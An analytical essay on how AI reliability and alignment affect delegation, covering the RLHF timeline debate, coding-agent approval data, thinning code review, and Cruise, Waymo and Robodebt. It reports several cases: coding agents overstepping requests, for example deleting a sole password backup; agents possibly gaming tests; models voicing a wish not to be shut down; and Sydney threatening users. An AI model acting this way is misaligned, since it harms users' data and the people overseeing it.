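A free chat window is only worth visiting if the model behind it answers the question. People later disagreed about whether OpenAI needed RLHF to make the model follow instructions, but they all assumed that it would have had to train or prompt the model to do so somehow. The case is therefore strong evidence that making a model follow its users' intentions widens its use. It is weaker evidence about delegation in the fuller sense, because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads the answer before acting on it.

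### How much sooner?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the deeper problems of the approach, such as what happens when people can't tell whether an AI's work is good. He thought someone had to get the simple version working before others would study how it fails. Several proposals for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors also use the same techniques.

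He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. He wrote that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good answers works nearly as well. As it became more important, other people would have developed it anyway. Holding it back would also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, then catch up more abruptly once they noticed. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

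Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that at least half of this was due to RLHF. He rejected the argument that others would have done it anyway, saying that the only other laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, much of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried this or something equally good. Habryka didn't think that settled it, because the team's leader, John Schulman, also cared about safety and might not have done the work if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

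Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. They still disagreed about how much the money affects the pace of AI development.

| Whose guess | What caused the speed-up | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
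|---|---|---|
| Christiano | his own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The top and bottom rows aren't comparable, because ChatGPT's release involved far more than Christiano's research. Guesses about the same event differ by a factor of between 2 and 16. Habryka's is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment does, and because he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had completely changed the race between companies. He also worried that more large competitors would make regulation harder, a harm that an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

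Christiano thought the public would soon have found out what language models could do anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the public's discovery forward by no more than that, although OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later or more quietly without ChatGPT's success. Christiano said he generally puts more weight on fundamentals, such as better hardware and larger models, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular events. One episode can't settle their disagreement, and none of these figures is based on a measurement.

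Christiano also argued more generally that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to side effects, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. That may be right on average, but the critics argue that RLHF was an exception, safety research that turned an awkward text predictor into something millions of people wanted. Christiano agrees with the critics that making AI more reliable makes companies more likely to deploy it. He wrote elsewhere that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of AI, and that its tendency to state falsehoods confidently stops companies like Google from deploying it.

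The claim that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway implies that doing it early did less good as well as less harm, because safety researchers gained only a little time to study its flaws. Christiano partly conceded this, saying the best argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited.

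### The substitutes

Whether RLHF mattered to the timing depends on what OpenAI could have used in its place. The obvious candidate is supervised fine-tuning alone, the first of the three steps, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to an imitation-trained model of the same size 73% of the time. They rated the imitation-trained model above GPT-3 with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also trained models on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. These models did slightly worse than the imitation-trained one, probably because the collections consist largely of questions with easily checked answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

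So RLHF was better, but a company without it would still have had something to sell. OpenAI itself sold a model trained in a similar way without RLHF, according to a comparison cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. That model, text-davinci-002, had learned by imitating human-written answers and its own most highly rated ones, while the newer text-davinci-003, released the same week as ChatGPT, was "a true" RLHF model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. But text-davinci-002 also relied on people rating answers, so it doesn't fully show what a company could have sold without human feedback.

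One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good responses and more to prevent bad ones, and that companies base their release decisions largely on the bad ones. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which soon began threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behavior as a sign that the best alternative to RLHF gives a product too erratic to make money. Another commenter replied that Sydney was just poorly made, since it repeated itself in ways that better imitation-trained models didn't. Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time, and this gave mischievous users a way to steer it.

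Sydney is awkward for both sides of the wider argument. Microsoft released it despite its faults, as people who think companies will deploy AI however well aligned it is would predict. But if Habryka is right about the race, Microsoft hurried partly because of ChatGPT's success, so one company's better aligned product helped to lower another's standard for deployment.

### Whether RLHF makes hidden problems worse

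A separate complaint is about what RLHF does to the models themselves. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a 2024 post, argues that it both advances AI and hides misalignment. A sharper version came in response to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 post in which Wei Dai argues that solving the safety problems leaders can see brings deployment forward while the ones they can't see remain. The first commenter wasn't much worried about that, but thought that the ways people make progress on visible problems often make the hidden ones "actively worse", and RLHF was his central example. He is John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, since *Illegible and Legible problems both exist in AI safety research*, another participant's contribution to the discussion, credits the point to "JohnW".

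Wentworth didn't explain the mechanism there, but one possible mechanism is that RLHF rewards what raters like, so it trains away the faults they notice and can reinforce those they miss. In a harmless case of this, InstructGPT often hedged when a plain answer was available. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

Covering up problems is different from making them worse. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a reviewer would catch 90 of them. Training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10. With the reviewer in place, 10 errors get through, as before. If a firm responds by dropping the reviewer, as the insurer did, 20 get through, but the harm comes from the firm's response rather than the training itself. Wentworth's charge would hold only if training raised the number of errors that reviewers miss above 10, for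 instance by teaching the model to make its mistakes look convincing.

There is little evidence that it did so in the models of that period. Commenters on Christiano's post discussed a 2022 Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down. One pointed out that the study found much the same behaviour in large models trained without RLHF. Christiano accepted that RLHF can produce behaviour that only looks fine, but he thought RLHF made such problems easier to study, because researchers can deliberately train a model with weak raters and have stronger ones check the result. He also doubted that leaving the visible faults in place would force companies to find deeper solutions, since they would probably patch the faults more crudely.

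### What has changed since 2022

Developers have since simplified this kind of training. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several methods that learn from human judgments without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, from 2023, adjusts the language model itself so that the answer people chose becomes more likely relative to the one they rejected. Kahneman-Tversky optimization needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, rather than a comparison between answers. These methods came too late to be alternatives for training the original ChatGPT, but they suggest that someone would soon have found a simple way to learn from human preferences.

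Developers have also replaced some human feedback with automated feedback. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method in which an AI model compares answers against a list of written principles, which removes the need for human ratings of harmfulness. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that it had trained largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code. This kind of training builds skill as well as obedience, so it is much harder than with InstructGPT to tell which made a model more reliable. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may get better at doing what the programmer wanted, or only at passing tests.

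## How much programmers let coding agents do without approval

A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's files and tools. If a programmer asks it to fix a login page, it reads the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Programmers decide many times a day how closely to watch their agents, and the software records many of those decisions. That makes programming the best place to study whether people delegate more to AI as it becomes more reliable.

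Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed an approval prompt every time it was about to change a file or run a command. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or set a rule that always allowed actions of that kind. Users could also turn off every prompt by starting the program with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the prompts, and after many clicks people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In March 2026, the company added a middle option called auto mode, in which software makes the approval decisions and blocks actions that look risky (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026).

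Shared projects usually have a second check, the pull request, where a colleague can read a programmer's finished changes before merging them into the main code. Someone who turns off the prompts may still read every line at this stage, so delegation is complete only when nobody checks the agent's work at either stage.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, the service through which other firms build on its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

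These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These were unusually keen users. People who gave up after a bad experience never reached that many sessions, so part of the rise may come from their dropping out. Anthropic adds that the program asked for approval by default, and some users may have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred.

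Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counted a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

A user who approves each step can prevent a mistake by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. When the agent runs without asking for approval, the user can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for problems, though it notes that they may also be attempting harder tasks.

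How often users interrupt Claude doesn't show how well they watch it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate therefore isn't a count of mistakes caught. The data also doesn't show whether a user who didn't interrupt was watching closely or not at all.

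The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months studied. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users arrived and people returned from their holidays to more routine work.

On the API, people were less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

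### What the prompts were worth

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *Why Claude Code made "auto mode" the default*. Anthropic also had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the experiment was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters changed one prompt to an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of testers who noticed fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

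Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, the decline over a session fits the idea that repeated clicking dulls attention. At the prices used for the hypothetical firm in the 2020 section, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of failures would be worth paying only if the AI failed on more than 11% of tasks. For a reviewer who caught 90%, the threshold would be 1.7%.

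Users were much more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, according to ITmedia. A person who reads the plan and skips the individual prompts might therefore have more influence over the work than one who clicks through every prompt.

Removing a weak human check reduces safety only slightly, particularly if software that catches more replaces it. It still increases delegation, because a person no longer makes the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who spend their time overseeing lose the skills they need to do it, and are least prepared for the rare events when oversight matters most. If so, people may get worse at watching for trouble the longer they do it. One remedy the paper lists is to have users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

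The new default also means that working without approval prompts is no longer a usable measure of trust on those plans. Before August, it gave some indication of trust because users had to choose to turn the prompts off, but now they are off unless a user chooses to keep them.

### More code, thinner review

Anthropic reports one of the highest shares of AI-written code among companies that publish a figure. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the merged lines it can trace to Claude. It thinks the true share is higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other programs, not people.

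Other companies have reported much less. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive put the share at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

These figures show who wrote the code, not who checked it. Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review Claude's work, but that human review has become a bottleneck. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

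A company outside the AI laboratories had the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number roughly doubled in ten months.

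| Measure at the firm studied by He and colleagues | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the shares in the table start from roughly the same date as the pull request count, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and more per reviewer, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

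He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a defect that took a year to surface, or code that works but is hard to maintain. Still, there was no obvious surge in missed failures that would have given the firm a reason to bring its reviewers back.

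Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% before agents arrived to below 30% afterwards.

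When someone does review an agent's work, that person is often the one who asked for it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 and found that only one developer handled the pull request in 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Projects merged 81.2% of these pull requests and 80.3% of those that several people handled. The study didn't track how the code fared after it was merged.

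### What holds autonomy back

The interviews by Pan and colleagues give a more cautious picture of agents in 2025. In 16 of the 20 systems they studied in depth, developers had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks before anything reached the live system. Some teams kept using old models because systems built around them broke with newer ones. Better models therefore don't automatically get more freedom, and a team may have to rebuild its safeguards before it can use a newer model at all.

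Pan and colleagues also found that coding is one of the few areas where an agent's work is quick to check, because programmers can test the code. The developers of an AI agent for insurance learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Insurers may therefore be slower than programmers to drop human review. They could also drop it for bad reasons and take longer to discover the mistake.

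In the third quarter of 2026, the research firm SlashData asked 2,063 developers what limits the autonomy they give agents. Only 7% said nothing did, according to ITmedia's *Invisible running costs hold back agents' autonomy*. Another 34% said it was hard to estimate the cost of a task before running it. SlashData found that the three most common reasons were all about control, such as what the agent can access, how much code it changes and how much it spends, and that the agents' ability mattered less.

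This somewhat supports the link from alignment to delegation. A developer who worries that an agent will touch the wrong files would presumably worry less about one that stuck to its instructions. But people don't always know why they do things, and better alignment would do little to make bills predictable.

### What the data can separate

Between 2025 and 2026, models became more skilled and probably better at following instructions. Meanwhile, managers pushed their staff to use them, vendors changed their prices and the tools improved. Any of these could have led people to delegate more.

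Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if reliability leads to delegation. But a more skilled model needs less correction even if it is no better aligned, and a person who intervenes less because less goes wrong may be watching just as closely.

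The dates of model releases are weak evidence on whether capability or alignment explains the growth in delegation. Anthropic notes that its longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and infers that capability can't be the whole explanation. But people may take weeks to switch to a new model and longer to trust it, which could hide any jump. The same argument would also count equally against alignment, since better aligned models arrive in releases too.

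He and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on their own data. They estimated how much developers' output jumped after each of three model releases, then repeated the calculation for an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded they couldn't separate the models' improvement from everything else that changed from month to month. Knowing which model each developer used probably wouldn't have solved this, because developers took up new models gradually while also using AI more.

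Output rose only about 10% at the date of the mandate, and most of the growth came as individual developers gained experience with the tools. Management pressure may have prompted them to start, but it doesn't explain when the gains came. The firm set no spending limits, so price didn't hold these developers back either, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

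After the mandate, an AI-written pull request was about as likely to get a human review as another pull request by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. If reviewers had skipped AI-written code because they trusted it, it should have received fewer reviews. Review became thinner for all pull requests, which suggests that the main cause was the number of them. The comparison is imperfect because the firm decided which pull requests to label as AI-written and began approving some automatically towards the end.

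This route to delegation differs from the one in the original worry. The firm no longer had enough reviewers for the amount of code, so each review delayed other work. That supports people who think companies will delegate regardless of progress on alignment. Their opponents can reply that the firm probably wouldn't have merged three times as much code if the AI had kept breaking its product. Both may be right, because the AI's reliability may have made the firm willing to merge more code, and the extra code may then have weakened review. The data don't show how much of that reliability came from alignment.

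### A study that could isolate alignment

To find out, researchers would need two agents that are equally skilled but differ in how often they exceed their instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that can measure this difference. It classes an action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without the user's explicit or implicit authorisation. In one test, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and an old-looking backup with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the backup. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

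Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior from honest mistakes, such as deleting a file that the agent believes is a test file but other people are using. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. That is a failure of intent alignment, while many honest mistakes are failures of skill. *SNARE* (2026) points out that standard coding tests miss overeager behavior because they count a run as a success if the agent finishes the task, whatever else it does. Two agents with the same score could therefore treat the user's other files very differently.

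Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on four products and six models. Changing the model within one product moved the overeager rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. The product mattered more, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The product with the lowest rates, OpenHands, asks the user before continuing. To isolate the model's effect, an experiment would have to keep the product the same.

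How often agents overstep also depends on how the request is worded. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. Programmers seldom write such statements. In another study, agents given 2,208 vague requests crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, according to Playtech's *A single sentence changed Claude Code's behaviour*. The scenarios are designed to tempt an agent, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

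Equally skilled systems may need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The difference may not be due to alignment, since people could also check less if a system were better at signaling when it is unsure.

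A company that makes a coding agent could run the experiment as follows.

1. Train two versions of one model, giving only one of them extra training to stay within the user's request. Check that they score the same on coding tests and differ on overeager actions.
2. Assign programmers to a version at random, without telling them which they have. Keep the price, speed and interface the same, and leave approval prompts on by default.
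3. Follow them for several months, since Anthropic's users changed their habits over hundreds of sessions. Record when they turn off the prompts and how much of the agent's code they merge without reading.

If the programmers with the better behaved version delegated more, alignment would be the likely cause. A third group, with a version that was more skilled but just as overeager, would show whether skill has a larger effect. If 20% of one group and 30% of another worked without approval prompts, about 300 programmers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap between 20% and 25% would take about 1,100 per group.

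The two versions would be hard to make equal, because an agent that stops to ask permission takes more of the user's time, and one that oversteps may finish some tasks that the other can't. The programmers would also need backups. The experiment would cover only individual habits, so to learn whether firms dismiss reviewers, researchers would have to assign whole companies or departments to each version, which would be slower and far more expensive.

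A finding of no difference would also be informative. People respond to the failures they see, and if an agent oversteps in one session in a thousand, a user has about a 47% chance of seeing no overstepping in 750 sessions. Programmers might then trust both versions equally, and the better aligned one would do less damage without leading anyone to delegate more.

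## Cruise's driverless taxis and Australia's Robodebt: when unreliable automation is withdrawn and when it is kept

A programmer whose agent deletes the wrong file can turn the approval prompts back on, but a pedestrian or welfare recipient harmed by someone else's automation has to rely on its operator or a public authority to withdraw it. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and the company lost its permits 22 days later. Australia's government, by contrast, spent more than four years using Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who didn't owe it.

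Cruise's cars used machine learning to drive, and Robodebt was little more than a formula. Nobody has suggested that either system pursued a goal its operator hadn't given it, so the two cases are evidence about reliability and not about intent alignment in the strict sense. They are still relevant because if people hand over work when a system proves reliable, we would expect them to take it back when it proves unreliable.

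### How Cruise lost its permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Fortune (2024) called it the most serious incident in the company's history.

On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California, suspended Cruise's permits to run a driverless service and to test without a driver. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department had decided that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise met officials the day after the collision and failed to disclose that the car had moved again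 after hitting the woman.

A law firm that later investigated found no intention to deceive and blamed technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Whether or not Cruise meant to deceive, the suspension isn't a clear example of a regulator enforcing a standard of reliability, because Cruise might have kept some of its permits if it had described the whole incident at once.

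Under the DMV's suspension, Cruise could keep testing only with a safety driver in the car. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States and resumed supervised driving in 2024, but it never again carried the public without drivers. Its owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the business when it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

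The fines were tiny by comparison. In January 2024, Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, Fortune reported. Losing permission to operate hurt the company, and only the state could revoke that permission. Two state agencies, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, share authority over driverless cars. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the companies expand there, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission approved an unlimited expansion, and the city could only ask it to reconsider.

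### Waymo's safety record

After Cruise failed, its main rival, Waymo, kept growing, so riders didn't go back to human drivers for good. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

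Waymo itself has published the most detailed evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. It compares its cars' crash rates over the 271.3 million miles they had driven without a human driver by June 2026 with those of people driving in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its own crashes from federally required reports and human crashes from police records. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

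By this method, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury over the same distance, while Waymo had 3. They would have had about 1,024 crashes with any injury, while Waymo had 183. The reduction is large in every city but varies by type of crash. Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes with an injury. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

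Waymo has an interest in the result, but peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and the crash data are public, so outsiders can check the calculation. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury figures for crashes missing from police records, which probably favours the human drivers. Americans suffer slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths with much confidence.

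Even a perfect count of crashes would miss failures that don't involve a collision. When a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze at the dead traffic lights, and the remote staff who normally help them were overwhelmed. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and the city's emergency dispatchers spent nearly three hours on the phone to Waymo. This burden fell on people outside the company, and Waymo's crash statistics don't include it. The mayor had trouble reaching Waymo at first, but the company stopped the service that day after he demanded it.

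### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where California's regulators turned out to have the most reason to worry. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July. In early November, three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose.

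On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in every other market too (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company said the Burlingame incident caused no injuries or collisions. Later that month it recalled about 4,500 cars because 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026).

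The ban covers only part of Waymo's service, and its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. In August, between the two sets of freeway incidents, the Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion that brought the company's territory to 18 counties. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles to the commission in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). So California seems to have let the company expand where it did well and stopped it where it kept failing, which is close to what we would expect if each kind of road had its own deployment bar.

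Ridership suggests that such limits give Waymo a reason to fix its cars. Rides in California were lower in July and August, then reached a record in September, after the freeways reopened. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, though he can't rule out other causes.

Some states have less strict requirements. In *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (Texas Public Radio, 2026), Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, said the two companies started in Austin because of Texas's permissive regulations and the city's openness to new technology. Tesla had 42 driverless cars registered in the state in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. Companies can partly choose the standard they must meet by choosing where to launch, so good performance doesn't explain all of the growth in driverless taxis.

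### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on unemployment or student payments had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment fell as those earnings rose. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, usually for the whole year. Robodebt's software spread each total evenly across the fortnights, and if the average was higher than what a person had reported, it treated the difference as undeclared income.

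An example with invented, simplified numbers shows how that goes wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights, and receives a A$500 payment in each. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, that income would have reduced each payment by A$450. The software therefore bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

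Averaging works for someone with a steady wage but fails for people whose income varies, such as casual workers and students, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits.

Officials had used averaging before, but staff investigated only about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and the department issued debts to those who couldn't or who never saw the letter.

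Robodebt began in July 2015 and grew quickly from 2016. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

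### What officials knew

In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to work out a person's income for each fortnight. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless indicated that the law did not need to change.

By early 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated and recommended improvements, but didn't call the scheme unlawful. The royal commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. Rulings at that level applied only to the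 person who brought the case, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so officials could cancel one debt and keep pursuing the others. In 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging couldn't support the debts, but the department never asked for a final version.

The scheme collapsed after a legal aid service challenged it in the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an alleged debt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. The government stopped raising them in November and conceded Amato's case that month.

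In 2020, the government agreed to refund the money it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and calculated that the scheme had cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The commission's findings led to a new claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

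### A language model at Veterans Affairs

Governments have since used language models in a similar way. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up under President Trump, was looking for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One of its engineers, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used an OpenAI model to judge, from part of each contract, whether the department could do without that contract. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

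ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June. The program showed the model only about the first 10,000 characters of a contract, which might not include what the contract was for. The model also misread prices, concluding that more than 1,000 contracts were worth $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia accepted that the program had made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to simply do what it recommended.

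ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before it cancelled any, which would make the program, at least formally, an aid to a human decision. It isn't clear how much the list influenced the decisions or whether the people who made the cuts knew about its errors.

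The case does show that a government team began using a language model for decisions about veterans' services within weeks and with very little testing, as people who expect AI to be deployed regardless would predict. Some of the fault lay in the model and some in a program that gave it only a small part of the contract, so a better aligned model would have fixed only part of the problem.

### Why the outcomes differed

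| | Cruise | Waymo on freeways | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost of a failure | the injured woman, then the company | road workers and other drivers, who faced the danger | welfare recipients |
| How visible it was | a serious injury on a public street, but Cruise didn't disclose the dragging at first | widely shared video and repeated incidents | hundreds of thousands of separate letters |
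| Who could stop it | a state regulator | a state regulator | the government running it, or a court |
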